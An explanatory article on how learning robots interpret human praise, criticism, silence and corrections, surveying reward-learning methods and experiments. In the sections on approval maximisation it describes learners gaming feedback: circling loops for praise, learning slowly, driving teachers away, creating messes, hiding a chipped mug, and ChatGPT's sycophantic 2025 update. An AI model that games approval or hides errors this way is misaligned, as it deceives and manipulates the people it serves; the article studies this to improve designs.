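# How learning robots can interpret ambiguous human feedback: criticism, silence, corrections and sudden reactions

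## What does a person's reaction tell a learning robot?

Interactive robot learning is the field of robotics in which a machine improves at a task by interacting with a person. The person may show the robot what to do, praise it, scold it, push it, or just be in the room while it works. Researchers call this person the teacher, whether or not they mean to teach. The field exists largely because designers cannot know in advance what every owner will want. Cederborg (2017), in *Artificial learners adopting normative conventions from human teachers*, gives the example of one system that ships to many people with different preferences. Baraka, Idrees and colleagues, in *Human-Interactive Robot Learning*, observe that ordinary users cannot yet teach a robot as they would train a pet, a child or a junior colleague.

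Suppose a household robot has just washed a mug and is putting it on the open shelf above the sink. Its teacher, standing by the kitchen table, might say "no", say nothing, move the robot's arm by hand, or gasp.

When a robot puts a mug on a shelf and its teacher says "no", the teacher could mean that mugs belong in the cupboard. The teacher could also mean that the shelf is fine but the mug is too near the edge, that the robot set it down too hard, that the mug is still wet, or that the plates should have come first. The teacher may also be objecting to what they expect the robot to do next, or may be talking to someone else.

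Silence is also hard to interpret. The teacher may be content, may have seen the robot do this too often to comment, may have been looking at a phone, or may dislike the shelf and plan to move the mug later. If the teacher pushes the arm towards the cupboard, that suggests the mug belongs there, but the teacher may only have been keeping the arm away from a wine glass, and the spot where they let go may not matter. A gasp might mean that the mug is about to fall, that the arm moved faster than the teacher expected, or that the teacher is delighted to see the robot finally succeed.

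The robot must choose one of these interpretations or assign probabilities to several. The effect of a wrong interpretation depends on how the robot uses the signal.

### Situation, action and outcome

Most of this research uses methods from reinforcement learning, the study of how a machine can learn by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. The robot observes its situation (the mug is in its hand, the cupboard is shut) and picks an action. The situation then changes, and the robot receives a number, the reward, for what just happened. It then picks its next action based on the new situation, and the process repeats.

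A robot's policy is its rule for choosing an action in each situation. A reward function assigns a scalar, or single number, to each combination of situation and action. The robot tries to make the total reward over time as large as possible, and in most versions of this approach later rewards count for less than immediate ones. A discount factor between 0 and 1 sets how much less. At 0.9, a reward one step later counts for 90 per cent of its original value, and a reward two steps later counts for 81 per cent.

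Suppose a designer writes a reward function for the kitchen that gives 4 points for a mug on the shelf, 10 for a mug in the cupboard and nothing for anything else. The shelf takes one step, and the cupboard takes two because the robot must first open the door. With a discount factor of 0.9, the shelf is worth 4, while opening the door and then putting the mug in the cupboard is worth 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9. A robot that maximizes long-run value therefore opens the door, whereas one that considers only the next reward chooses the shelf.

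A situation has a value too: the total that the robot can expect from there if it follows its current policy. If the robot picks between shelf and cupboard by tossing a coin, standing at the sink with a mug is worth the average of 4 and 9, or 6.5. The advantage of an action is how much better it is than what the current policy would achieve on average. Zhang, Torabi and colleagues (2021), in *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks*, give the standard definition:

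A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

Here Q is the value of taking action a in situation s and following the policy afterwards, and V is the value of the situation. For the coin-tossing robot, the shelf has an advantage of 4 − 6.5 = −2.5, and opening the cupboard has an advantage of +2.5.

Once the robot has improved enough to open the cupboard every time, the value of standing at the sink rises to 9 and the advantage of opening the cupboard falls to 0. The action is as good as before, but it is now compared with a higher standard. So if a teacher's praise follows an action's advantage rather than its value, the praise will stop just as the robot masters the job.

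### A reward and evidence about a reward

In the kitchen example, the reward function defines the task. The cupboard scores higher than the shelf because the designer gave them rewards of 10 and 4, and if the teacher prefers the shelf, nothing in the robot's calculations will reveal the mistake. The teacher's "no" is evidence of what the teacher wants rather than a definition of the task, because it is more likely if the teacher wants one thing than if the teacher wants another.

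The strength of the evidence depends on the person. Suppose the robot initially assigns equal probability to its teacher wanting mugs in the cupboard or on the shelf. It estimates that someone who wants the cupboard would say "no" to a shelved mug eight times in ten, and that someone who wants the shelf would say it once in ten, for some unrelated reason. After hearing "no", the robot should put the probability of the cupboard at 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.1), or about 89 per cent. If the teacher often complains, and says "no" to a well-placed mug six times in ten, the probability rises only to about 57 per cent.

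Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, extend this treatment to a very wide range of human behaviour, including the reward function a designer writes, which they treat as evidence of the reward the designer intended. Their method is to identify what else the person could have done and what robot behaviour each option stands for. Suppose the teacher switches the robot off while it is moving the mug to the shelf. This stands for an arm frozen in mid-air, whereas the alternative, doing nothing, stands for a mug on the shelf. The robot can infer that the teacher probably preferred the frozen arm. The inference isn't certain because Jeon and colleagues assume that people choose better options more often but don't always choose the best. In their model, the probability of an option grows exponentially with its reward, and a separate parameter sets how reliable the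 person is.

A robot can treat a person's score as a reward to increase or as evidence to explain. *A social learning formalism for learners* (Cederborg and Oudeyer, 2014) takes the second view, treating any score a person gives as "a teacher signal to be interpreted, not a value to be maximized". Such a robot is harder to build because it never gets a measurement of how well it is really doing, but it can allow for the possibility that the teacher pressed the wrong button.

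### The assumption inside every algorithm

A programmer might hope to avoid this interpretation by giving the teacher a plus button and a minus button, and telling the robot to maximise the number of plus presses less the number of minus presses. Cederborg points out that this rule makes several assumptions about people, although it appears to make none. It treats one plus as exactly cancelling one minus, and it counts no press as zero whether the teacher is satisfied or has left the house. It also assumes that a larger total means the robot is closer to doing what the teacher wants. Together these assumptions are a theory about a person, which may be true of some teachers but can be false.

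Cederborg and Oudeyer proposed in 2014 that every learning algorithm contains a testable assumption about how a teacher's signals depend on what the teacher wants, and they therefore call the algorithm an interpretation hypothesis. By what the teacher wants, they mean the teacher's informed preferences, which are what the teacher would want for themselves if they knew and understood everything they would consider relevant. An algorithm that copies the teacher's movements contains the assumption that those movements are good ones. Cederborg's counterexample is a teacher who eats sweets in front of the television but doesn't want the robot to copy this, or to treat tooth damage as a goal and find a more efficient way to achieve it.

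For the two buttons, Cederborg and Oudeyer list several hypotheses. A press might compare the robot's latest action with the best action the teacher has seen, the best action possible, the last seven actions, or the last two. These hypotheses lead to different predictions. Suppose the robot has been putting mugs on a shelf for weeks and then puts ten in a row into the cupboard, where the teacher wants them. If the buttons report how good each action is in itself, all ten should get a plus. If the teacher compares each action with the previous seven, the plus presses should stop at the eighth mug, because the previous seven actions were just as good. If the teacher compares it with the previous two, they should stop at the third. A teacher who compares every action with the best possible one would never press plus, since the robot can at most equal that standard. The robot can therefore use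 the record of presses to update its belief in each hypothesis.

Baraka and colleagues describe three ways in which existing systems use the same evaluation. Suppose the teacher's "no" reaches the robot as −1. One system adds the −1 to the running total it is trying to maximise, as if it were a reward from the environment. Another uses it to learn to predict the rating that each action will get. A third treats it roughly as an advantage, so that −1 means the action was worse than what the robot usually does.

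None of these hypotheses will be exactly right about a real person. Cederborg accepts this and compares them to a robot's map of a forest, which is always wrong somewhere but can still be better or worse than another map. This modest standard seems right. A robot that allows for the possibility that "no" sometimes refers to something other than its last movement already has a better model of the person than one that doesn't.

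### Kinds of signal

Baraka and colleagues find four main kinds of teaching signal in the literature: demonstration, correction, evaluation and ranking. In a demonstration the teacher performs the task, and in a ranking the teacher puts several attempts in order, so both take some forethought. The ambiguous signals are the quicker reactions people usually have when, for example, they have just watched a robot put a mug on the wrong shelf.

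With **evaluative feedback**, the teacher judges what the robot did without showing what it should have done. Examples include button presses, a score from one to five, and a bare "no". Its main attraction is that it takes the teacher little effort, but the robot has to find the better action for itself. The robot also has to work out which earlier action or event the feedback refers to. This problem is called credit assignment, and it gets harder the longer the teacher takes to react.

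A robot can read **silence** as tacit agreement, though many systems treat it as missing data, as Metz, Lindner and colleagues (2024) note in *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning*. If it does, it should give extra weight to the comments a teacher volunteers, because people tend to speak up only when they feel strongly. In *Teaching is a Process*, Hilpert, Baraka and Broekens (2026) list deliberately withholding feedback as a signal in its own right, which a teacher may use to let the robot become independent or to check that it has learned. They also point out that a teacher may stay out of the way for opposite reasons, either because the robot should know the task by now or because the teacher has run out of ideas. The meaning of silence depends a lot on the person's teaching strategy, which is their habit of when to praise, criticise or say nothing.

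**Corrections** change what the robot is doing. In *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025), they include pushing the robot into the right position and explicitly choosing a better action. *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback* (2025) sets out the usual assumption that the corrected motion serves the hidden aims of the task better than the original did. In *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning* (2026), the teacher can rearrange the scene instead of touching the robot, which in the kitchen would mean moving the mug from the shelf to the cupboard. An intervention, in which the teacher stops the robot or takes over while it acts, is similar to a correction, but a plain stop doesn't show the robot how to improve.

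**Implicit feedback** is information that a person gives off without meaning to instruct: the gasp, a frown, a glance at the cupboard. Some of it is beyond the person's control. *Aligning Humans and Robots via Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* (2025) concerns error-related potentials, electrical responses in the brain that arise involuntarily when someone perceives a mistake and that sensors on the scalp can pick up. Jeon and colleagues speak of leaked information, and they find it even in the state of a room. Shoes in a neat row by the door are evidence that somebody wants them there, and so is a cupboard already full of mugs. (Metz and colleagues use "implicit" more broadly, to include speech and gesture, because a robot needs a statistical model to turn those into numbers as well.)

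**Speech** can replace several other signals. "Not there" evaluates, "in the cupboard" corrects, and "that one is for paintbrushes" gives the robot a fact it could not learn from a push. In *Learning Rewards from Linguistic Feedback* (2020), the teacher knows the reward function and the learner does not, so the learner uses each remark to revise its beliefs about what the teacher values. Words still need interpretation. Jeon and colleagues give the example of "Do not go into the water", which a robot could obey by never moving. A listener rules out that reading by reasoning that anyone who wanted the robot to stand still would have said so.

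A teacher who can give several of these signals also chooses which one to use, and Jeon and colleagues suggest that the robot should learn from that choice. If someone could have said "in the cupboard" but lunges for the off switch instead, they probably thought there was no time to talk.

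## Can a robot simply maximise approval?

The two-button rule is the simplest way to use a teacher's reactions. It counts praise as +1 and criticism as −1, and the robot tries to maximise the total. The designer can then use ordinary reinforcement learning, with the teacher's reactions in place of a written reward function. If the robot hears "no" when it takes a mug to the shelf and "good" when it takes one to the cupboard, it should learn to choose the cupboard after enough attempts.

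Whether a robot can simply maximise approval depends on how people give praise and criticism. Maximising total approval leads the robot to the right policy only if that policy earns more approval from the same teacher than anything else the robot could do.

### What people do with a reward button

In *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers*, Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal (2006) asked 18 people to teach a simulated robot called Sophie to bake a cake. Sophie had flour, eggs, a spoon, a bowl and a tray in a video-game kitchen, and had to learn the right order of steps in a task with roughly 10,000 possible situations. Players could drag a mouse up or down at any moment to send a reward between −1 and +1, and could click on an object to make the reward about that object, but they could not tell Sophie what to do. The instructions described both kinds of reward as feedback.

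On average, 69.8 per cent of a player's rewards were positive. Most players gave more praise than criticism even in the first quarter of training, well before the robot was behaving correctly, so its improvement doesn't fully explain the imbalance. Some players told the researchers that they thought the robot would learn better from positive feedback. Thomaz and colleagues also suspected that players gave up on criticism because the robot showed no immediate reaction to it. In a follow-up that Thomaz and Breazeal published in 2008, some players had a separate button for encouragement, and their ordinary rewards were more evenly balanced between praise and criticism. So at least part of the surplus praise in the first study was probably meant to encourage the robot.

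If a robot tried to maximise its total reward, counting praise as +1 and criticism as −1, a 70/30 split would give it an average of 0.4 points per reward, and it would stop gaining points once it finished the cake. Cederborg points out that if a teacher praises more than they criticise and stops reacting once the robot has learned, the robot can collect more reward by deliberately learning slowly. If the teacher mostly criticises, the robot does best by making the sessions so unpleasant that the teacher gives up. Cederborg suggests asking the designer whether such a trick would count as a success. If it would annoy the designer, maximising approval was not the designer's real goal.

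Players also rewarded things that had not happened yet. For eight of the 18, fewer than half of their object clicks concerned the object the robot had last used. Thomaz and colleagues looked at rewards for the empty bowl and the empty tray when these sat on the shelf in front of the robot. Such a reward could not refer to any progress, so it had to mean something like "pick this up next". Fifteen of the 18 players gave such rewards. The learning algorithm could not represent hints about the future, so it treated each one as feedback on the situation the robot had just reached. If a player praised the bowl just after the robot had put down the spoon, the algorithm treated this as praise for putting down the spoon.

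Despite all this, 17 of the 18 players succeeded in teaching the task, which suggests that a cooperative teacher can make up for quite a lot of misinterpretation by adapting to the robot. Many players stopped clicking on objects once they noticed it made no difference, and most gave more rewards per action as training went on, apparently because they could see the robot improving.

### The rewarded loop

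Maximising the sum of feedback does more harm on tasks where the robot can undo its own progress. Suppose a robot has to follow a garden path to a door. Its teacher says "no" when it steps off the path (−1) and "good" for each step that brings it back and onward (+1). If the robot steps off and then takes three good steps to return to where it began, it has earned −1 + 3 = +2 and can repeat the loop. Going through the door is rewarded only once and ends the session, so a robot that maximises the sum will keep repeating the loop for as long as the teacher keeps reacting.

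Discounting later rewards does not necessarily stop the robot from circling. With a discount factor of 0.9, one circuit is worth −1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729, or about 1.44, and circling for ever is worth about 4.2. If the loop starts one step short of the door, the robot will go in only if the teacher's reaction to that last step is worth more than about 4.2 ordinary praises. With a discount factor of 0.5, the circuit is worth −0.125, so the robot has no reason to circle, but it also gives little weight to any reward more than a few steps away.

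A teacher could remove the incentive to loop by giving a penalty of 3 for the step off the path. More generally, the teacher could score each position by how close it is to the door, and react only to changes in that score. The penalty for leaving the path then equals the total reward for the steps back, and (ignoring discounting) every round trip adds up to zero. People would have to track their feedback carefully to do this, and Cederborg sees little reason to expect it of them.

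*Teaching with Rewards and Punishments* (Ho, Littman and colleagues, 2015) tested whether people leave such loops open, and *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements* (Ho, Cushman and colleagues, 2019) extended the work to three sets of experiments. In the basic task, 39 people watched virtual dogs on a grid of nine tiles. Each dog was supposed to walk up the left side and along the top to a house in the top right corner. The other four tiles were garden. Each person judged 24 single steps, which covered every possible move, on a scale from "a mild but uncomfortable shock" (−1) through scolding, nothing and praise to a few treats (+1).

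Of the 39 people, 36 gave feedback that left at least one loop with a positive total reward. The researchers had chosen one six-step circuit in advance: two steps up the path, one along it, and back to the start through the garden. On average, it gave a dog a total reward of +1.20. Thirty-five people thought a dog would prefer two scoldings followed by four praises to nothing at all, so they were not assuming that a scolding outweighs the praise that follows it.

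The feedback fell mostly into two patterns. Fifteen people praised correct steps and punished incorrect ones. Another 16 praised any step onto the path, including steps away from the house, so a dog could keep earning praise by pacing back and forth. Ho and colleagues had not predicted this second pattern. They suggest that these people may have been teaching "stay on the path" before teaching the rest.

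People might leave loops open only until they see a learner exploit one. To test this, Ho and colleagues had 540 people train learning programs over ten simulated days. Four of the six programs maximised the teacher's rewards. The other two treated each reward as evidence about which policy the teacher wanted. One of these started with all 2,592 possible policies equally likely. After each reaction, it updated these probabilities, much as the kitchen robot did after hearing "no", and then took the action most likely to be correct. Such a program has no incentive to repeat a loop, because a second scolding for entering the garden only raises the probability it assigns to the garden being wrong.

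People taught all six programs to stay on the path. They could also get the evidence-reading programs to the house, but the maximisers tended to stay outside and collect praise. A simulated teacher that punished backward steps and saved its large reward for the house eventually taught all six the whole task, so they were all able to learn it, though some learned faster than others. Human teachers did not cut their praise for the maximisers, even while the dog circled in front of them. In one experiment they gave slightly more praise to the programs that planned ahead, which were the best at exploiting it. Changing the dog to a four-year-old boy with muddy feet made little difference.

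The maximisers that people trained most successfully were generally those that maximised poorly and got stuck on a lesser reward. Improving the robot's planning would therefore make it harder to teach.

The reward for looping can shrink over time. In another experiment, the dog improved on a fixed schedule whatever people did, and they praised it less as it got better. After seven perfect days, the six-step loop was worth only +0.19, which the researchers could not distinguish from zero. But this doesn't help a robot that is already looping, because the robot would have to be doing the job perfectly to benefit.

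These experiments used small grid worlds and online workers who knew that the dogs and the boy were not real. *Exploring Teaching with Evaluative Feedback* found a similar tendency in a different setting, where people could use only praise and criticism to guide learners' choices in a complex space of concepts. None of these experiments used a physical robot. A household robot would probably have more loops to exploit, and some would be worse. Cederborg mentions a learner that secretly makes a mess to earn praise for cleaning it up. In the kitchen, the robot could take the clean mugs out of the cupboard at night and put them back at breakfast, and it would not receive the −1.

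### Do people treat praise as something to collect?

If people praise each other in ways that reward going in circles, one might expect children to take advantage of this. Ho and colleagues point out that children and dogs are good at pursuing rewards, so either people are very bad at teaching them or the learners treat praise as a message. They think the second explanation is more likely, but leave open whether parents create loops that their children exploit.

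In *Social is special*, Ho, MacGlashan and colleagues (2017) argue that human learners take praise as information about how valuable an action is. If praise were only a reward, a praised behaviour should fade once the praise stops, just as an animal stops visiting a place that no longer has food. They cite a study in which boys aged eight to eleven learned through praise or scolding whether to give away money they had won, and still behaved that way two weeks later. In another, children who received praise or stickers for eating a vegetable they disliked were still eating more of it three months after the rewards ended. This evidence is indirect, because stickers also had a lasting effect and a child who eats enough of a vegetable may come to like it.

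Ho and colleagues cite the psychologist Wulf-Uwe Meyer's finding that learners take praise as a good sign of their ability, and criticism as a bad one, when they believe the teacher doesn't know how able they are. The pattern reverses when they believe the teacher does know. Warm congratulations on an easy sum, for example, suggest that the teacher expected failure. A learner that counted all praise as +1 could not react this way, because the value of the same words would have to depend on what it believed the teacher knew.

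Adults seem to think about punishment in much the same way. Sarin, Ho and colleagues (2021), in *Punishment is Organized around Principles of Communicative Inference*, found that people expect a harmless punishment that carries a message to be as effective as a harmful one. These expectations may not match how people actually learn. People also enjoy praise, and Ho and colleagues concede that it probably works as a sign for "correct" partly because it is pleasant. But the evidence counts against the idea that human learners merely add up praise, as the simplest robot does.

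### Acting only on the next reaction

A designer can keep the scores and remove the loop by having the robot ignore future scores. TAMER, a method Bradley Knox and Peter Stone published in 2008 and 2009, does this. The robot learns to predict the teacher's reaction, H(s, a), to each action a in each situation s, and takes the action with the highest prediction.

At the edge of the garden path, the robot predicts −1 for stepping off and +1 for continuing, so it continues. Its calculation leaves out the three praises that would follow a detour, so they can't offset the −1. For the same reason, the robot gains nothing by learning slowly to prolong the session.

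The drawback is that the teacher now has to look ahead. In the earlier example, the shelf is worth 4 and the cupboard is worth 10, but the robot has to open a door to reach the cupboard. Suppose the teacher gives mild praise for a mug on the shelf and warm praise for a mug in the cupboard, but says nothing when the robot opens the door. The robot predicts some praise for using the shelf and no reaction to opening the door, so it uses the shelf every time. It will reach the cupboard only if the teacher thinks to praise it for opening the door.

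Such a robot has also learned to predict the teacher's reactions without learning the goal behind them. If someone leaves a chair across the path, it can't work out a way round, because it doesn't know that the teacher wants it at the door. Ho and colleagues similarly object that favouring immediate rewards prevents useful generalisation to later actions. Short-sightedness also doesn't help with the 16 people who praised every step on the path. A robot trained by one of them would predict praise for walking either towards the house or away from it, so it would have little reason to choose the house.

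### Scores that drift

Adding up reactions and predicting them both require a score to keep the same meaning over time. Yu, Aronson and colleagues (2023), in *From "Thumbs Up" to "10 out of 10"*, tested this by showing people the same clips twice. Ninety online workers watched 200 three-second clips of a robot arm trying to press a green button. Half the workers rated each clip good or bad, and the other half scored it from 0 to 10. The last 100 clips repeated the first 100 in the same order, but the workers were not told this.

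People who had two buttons gave the same answer both times for 76.3 per cent of clips, compared with the half that would match if they pressed at random. People with the longer scale repeated their exact score only 25.2 per cent of the time, but they were less erratic than that figure suggests. They came within two points of their first score 77.7 per cent of the time, compared with about 40 per cent for someone choosing at random.

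Unlike scatter, drift pushes the scores in one direction. For 74 of the 90 people, the average rating moved noticeably between the two halves, more often up than down, although the robot had done the same things in both. A robot maximising the raw score could mistake a teacher's growing generosity for an improvement in its own behaviour. On the longer scale, a typical person's ratings also differed significantly from those of 84 per cent of the others, so one teacher may give a 7 as praise and another as criticism.

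Yu and colleagues designed a filter called STEADY (Stabilizing TEacher Assessment DYnamics) to deal with this. It assumes that a teacher's scores come from two overlapping groups, one for behaviour they like and one for behaviour they don't. The filter divides the first 20 scores at their average, then tries each new score in both groups and keeps it in whichever one leaves the groups further apart. The boundary therefore depends on how the teacher scores, not on the middle of the scale. If someone gives 6 to bad moves and 9 to good ones, a fixed cutoff at 5 would count both as praise, whereas STEADY can learn to treat the 6 as criticism. It also gives more weight to scores far from the opposite group, and moves some borderline scores across when the groups overlap too much.

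The researchers then used TAMER to train a separate robot model from each person's ratings, and ran every model ten times on the real arm. Performance could range from −50 to 14. Models trained on filtered scores averaged 4.22 points higher than models trained on good-or-bad ratings and 5.12 points higher than models trained on the raw scores with 5 subtracted, so the extra detail in a ten-point scale brought no benefit without the filter.

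This result is useful, but it comes from one easy task with about half an hour of feedback per person. It doesn't address slower changes, such as a teacher becoming stricter over a year. The way STEADY starts could also cause problems for a robot that is already competent, because if its first 20 scores all lie between 7 and 9, the filter will still label the lower ones as criticism. Nor can the robot use rescaling to work out whether a low score was for its last movement, an earlier one, or what the teacher feared it would do next.

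### When approval is good enough

Even a perfectly consistent score would reflect only what the teacher notices. Cederborg lists concealment as one way to avoid criticism. A robot that chips a mug, for example, can avoid a "no" by pushing the mug to the back of the cupboard. TAMER does not prevent this, because it chooses the action with the best predicted reaction, which can be hiding the mug.

OpenAI had a related problem with a chatbot in April 2025, when it released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, that flattered users and agreed with them too readily. It withdrew the update within days. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, published that May, the company explained that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believed that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping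 flattery in check, and it acknowledged that user ratings can favour agreeable answers. Because OpenAI made several changes at once, it is hard to say how much the ratings contributed on their own. Small trials before the release had suggested that users liked the new version, which is roughly what one would expect when people approve of answers that are less useful to them.

Maximising approval is a reasonable method when each decision stands alone and the teacher can see the result. Ho and colleagues note that if the lesson is to press one particular lever once, a learner will press the same lever whether it treats praise as a reward or as information. A robot learning which of two cupboards a person prefers for mugs is in nearly the same position. The method can also work for longer jobs if the teacher saves most of the praise for the end and the robot cannot undo the job and earn it again.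 If the teacher is willing to comment on every stage, a short-sighted learner such as TAMER may be enough. Sophie's kitchen shows that attentive people can get a good result even from an algorithm that misinterprets some of their feedback. The method is less suitable for a robot that shares a home with someone for years, because the robot handles the same mugs every day, can take them out again to earn more praise, and does much of its work while nobody is looking.

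## What is a negative signal about?

A robot that treats "no" as evidence has no reason to go round in circles, but it must still decide what the "no" is evidence about. Suppose it sets a wet mug on the draining board and reaches for the next one, and the teacher says "bad". The teacher might mean the mug it has just put down or the reach it has just begun. They might dislike how the robot put the mug down or where the mug now is. They might think that no mug should ever go there, or only that the robot did better yesterday.

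### Which moment?

People usually give feedback about 0.2 to 0.8 seconds after the event it refers to, according to *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues, 2017). This delay hardly matters for a robot that acts once every few seconds. But many robots make several decisions a second, and Knox and Stone (2009), in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, judged that a person can't label each decision at that speed.

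The usual remedy is to spread the signal over recent actions, according to how likely each one is to have caused it. If the robot makes ten decisions a second, and its designer assumes that every delay between 0.2 and 0.8 seconds is equally likely, each of the six decisions in that interval gets a sixth of the blame. Decisions from the last fifth of a second get none, because nobody could have reacted to them yet. Some of the six probably didn't cause the signal, but they will also occur near praise on other occasions, so over many signals most of the blame should settle on the action that did. This fails if two actions always occur together. If the robot never turns towards the draining board without putting a mug on it, no amount of feedback at this delay will show which of the two the teacher dislikes.

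Another method, the eligibility trace, keeps a fading record of past decisions. Each signal changes all the decisions in the record, but affects the most recent ones most. MacGlashan and colleagues used this method on a robot that made a decision every 33 milliseconds. They moved each signal back by six decisions, or 0.2 seconds, to allow for the trainer's reaction time. For ordinary praise and criticism, the weight of an earlier decision then fell by 5 per cent with each new decision, halving in a little under half a second. For a special strong reward, the weight took nearly four minutes to halve, so the trainer could reward a whole sequence of decisions at its end.

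A teacher may also react much later than 0.8 seconds because they were distracted or hoped the robot would recover. Zhu, Meger and Dudek (2026) studied this problem in *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions*, using people who supervised a simulated car and took over when it drove badly. Marking all 30 steps before a takeover as bad gave poor results, which suggests that many of those steps were harmless.

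Their own method learns a cost for each action in each situation. The expert rates roughly how late each takeover came, from 1 (the car had made a minor mistake) to 4 (it had crashed, or the expert could not save it). The program then compares pairs of driving stretches. A stretch that ended in a takeover should have a higher total cost than one that did not, provided the expert was at least as tolerant during the first as during the second. An action that is equally common in both can't explain the difference, so the program should learn to assign higher costs to actions that occur mainly before takeovers.

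On a simulated motorway, 34 per cent of test drives with this method ended in a collision or other serious driving error, compared with 85 per cent for a program that only copied the expert's driving. The gains were smaller on a roundabout (24 against 36 per cent) and at a junction (40 against 45 per cent). When the researchers replaced the expert's estimates of their own lateness with the lateness they had asked the expert to aim for, the motorway figure rose to 58 per cent. A household robot could similarly ask its teacher whether they had noticed a mistake late, which is easier to answer than which of the robot's last 30 movements was wrong.

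Feedback can also come before the action it refers to, as when players in Sophie's kitchen praised an empty bowl to suggest picking it up. *Learning From Feedback on Actions Past and Intended* (Knox, Stone and Breazeal, 2012) gives the example of a child walking towards a dangerous street. An adult who shouts is reacting to what the child seems about to do, since the child has done nothing harmful yet. A robot that attributed the shout to its most recent steps would learn that walking on the pavement is bad.

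Knox and colleagues worked with Nexi, a humanoid robot on wheels that could move forward or back, turn left or right, or stay put. The robot announces its next action aloud while carrying out the current one. The trainer has one pair of buttons for judging what the robot is doing and another for judging what it has announced. The program keeps a separate window of recent events for each pair, spreads each reaction over the events in the matching window, and combines the results in a single model of what the trainer likes. The robot can therefore learn to avoid an action it has never performed.

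This was a prototype, and the researchers had not yet compared training with and without the extra buttons. The buttons also leave the hardest part to the teacher, who has to decide whether each reaction is about a past or a future action. Most people would say "no" in both cases. Knox and colleagues hoped that a later version could tell the difference from the pitch and volume of the teacher's voice.

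### The action or the result?

Even when the robot knows which moment the teacher means, it may not know whether the teacher is judging its action or the result. A teacher might naturally say "bad" when a soapy mug slips out of the robot's careful grip and breaks, even though the action may have been fine. They might also say it when the robot throws a mug into the cupboard and it happens to land safely, because throwing it was a bad action despite the fine result.

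In *Policy Shaping With Human Teachers*, Cederborg, Grover and colleagues use dancing as an example of a task where only the action matters. The dancer may finish where they started, so feedback on the final position would be useless. At the other extreme, only the final state matters. A teacher could in principle score results in such tasks, but only with the careful bookkeeping that people failed to do in the garden path task. Cederborg and colleagues therefore think it more realistic to assume that good choices tend to get good evaluations and bad choices bad ones.

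Policy shaping builds on this assumption. *Policy Shaping* (Griffith, Subramanian and colleagues, 2013) introduced the method with an algorithm called Advise. Advise treats each reaction as a label, "right" or "wrong", on the action the robot chose in that situation. The label may be mistaken, and C is the probability that it is correct.

Suppose an action has received p praises and q criticisms. If the action is good, the probability of that record is C^p × (1 − C)^q, because each praise was correct and each criticism was a mistake. If the action is bad, the probability is (1 − C)^p × C^q. A robot that starts with no opinion gives both possibilities a probability of one half. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on evidence, then says to divide the first expression by the sum of the two. After cancelling the factors they share, only the difference between praise and criticism,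 d = p − q, is left:

P(good) = C^d / (C^d + (1 − C)^d)

Cederborg and colleagues set C to 0.7 for real teachers, who are often wrong but still useful. If the probability that an action is good starts at 0.50, one praise raises it to 0.70, one criticism lowers it to 0.30, and two criticisms lower it to about 0.16. With a more reliable teacher, for whom C is 0.9, a single criticism lowers it to 0.10. If C is 0.5, the feedback is uninformative and the probability stays at 0.50.

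The robot can combine this with its own experience by multiplying the two sets of probabilities and rescaling the products to add up to one. If its own experience favours the shelf over the cupboard by 0.6 to 0.4, and the teacher has criticised the shelf once and praised the cupboard once, the products are 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18 for the shelf and 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.28 for the cupboard. The robot should then choose the cupboard about 61 per cent of the time.

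Griffith and colleagues tested Advise on small versions of two video games, Pac-Man and Frogger, with a simulated teacher. They compared each method with the same learner without a teacher and reported the gain as a share of the highest possible score. When the teacher commented on every action and was never wrong, Advise gained 0.77 in Pac-Man and 0.45 in Frogger, while adding the feedback to the game's own reward gained 0.54 and 0.11. When the teacher commented half the time and was right 80 per cent of the time, Advise still did best in Frogger but did worse than two of the three older methods in Pac-Man. Advise also had the advantage of knowing the teacher's true reliability, which a real robot would have to estimate. A later test with 26 human teachers also gave good results.

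The formula assumes that a teacher's mistakes are independent. Cederborg and colleagues acknowledge that someone who misjudges an action once may well misjudge it again. Suppose the teacher can't see from the table that the cupboard is full, and says "no" each of the ten times the robot puts a mug elsewhere. With C at 0.7, the formula gives a probability of about 1 in 5,000 that the robot is right, although all ten criticisms come from one mistake. Griffith and colleagues also assumed that the robot already knows which action each label refers to, and left credit assignment for later work.

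### Compared with what?

Teachers may call an action "right" or "wrong" by comparing it with the best possible action, the robot's recent attempts or its usual behaviour, although the labels suggest a fixed standard. Suppose a mug in the cupboard is worth 10 to the teacher, a mug on the draining board 6, and a mug left in the sink 0. A beginner robot chooses the cupboard 10 per cent of the time, the draining board 10 per cent and the sink 80 per cent, so its average is 0.1 × 10 + 0.1 × 6 + 0.8 × 0 = 1.6. With practice, it chooses the cupboard 80 per cent of the time and each of the others 10 per cent, which raises its average to 8.6.

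| Where the mug goes | Value | Compared with the best action | Compared with the beginner's average | Compared with the practised robot's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cupboard | 10 | 0 | +8.4 | +1.4 |
| Draining board | 6 | −4 | +4.4 | −2.6 |
| Sink | 0 | −10 | −1.6 | −8.6 |

A teacher who compares every action with the best one criticises the robot for putting the mug on the draining board throughout training. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* describes a simulated teacher of this kind, which scores behaviour by how far it falls short of an expert program's. A teacher who compares each action with the robot's usual behaviour praises the same placement at first and criticises it later, although it is worth as much as before. The last two columns show these comparisons, called advantages, for the three actions. If the teacher compares only with recent attempts, the reaction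 also depends on luck. A practised robot that usually does better would be praised for using the draining board if it had happened to leave its last two mugs in the sink.

Knox and Stone suspected in 2009 that trainers raise their standards as a learner improves, but had not tested this. MacGlashan and colleagues tested it by asking online workers to train a virtual dog to reach a yellow tile quickly without stepping on green ones. They told each worker that the dog was already "bad", "alright" or "good" at this, then had it walk twice at that level. Bad dogs crossed the green tiles, alright dogs took a safe detour, and good dogs took the shortest safe route. On the third walk every dog took the detour, and the researchers looked at the feedback workers gave to the first step of that detour.

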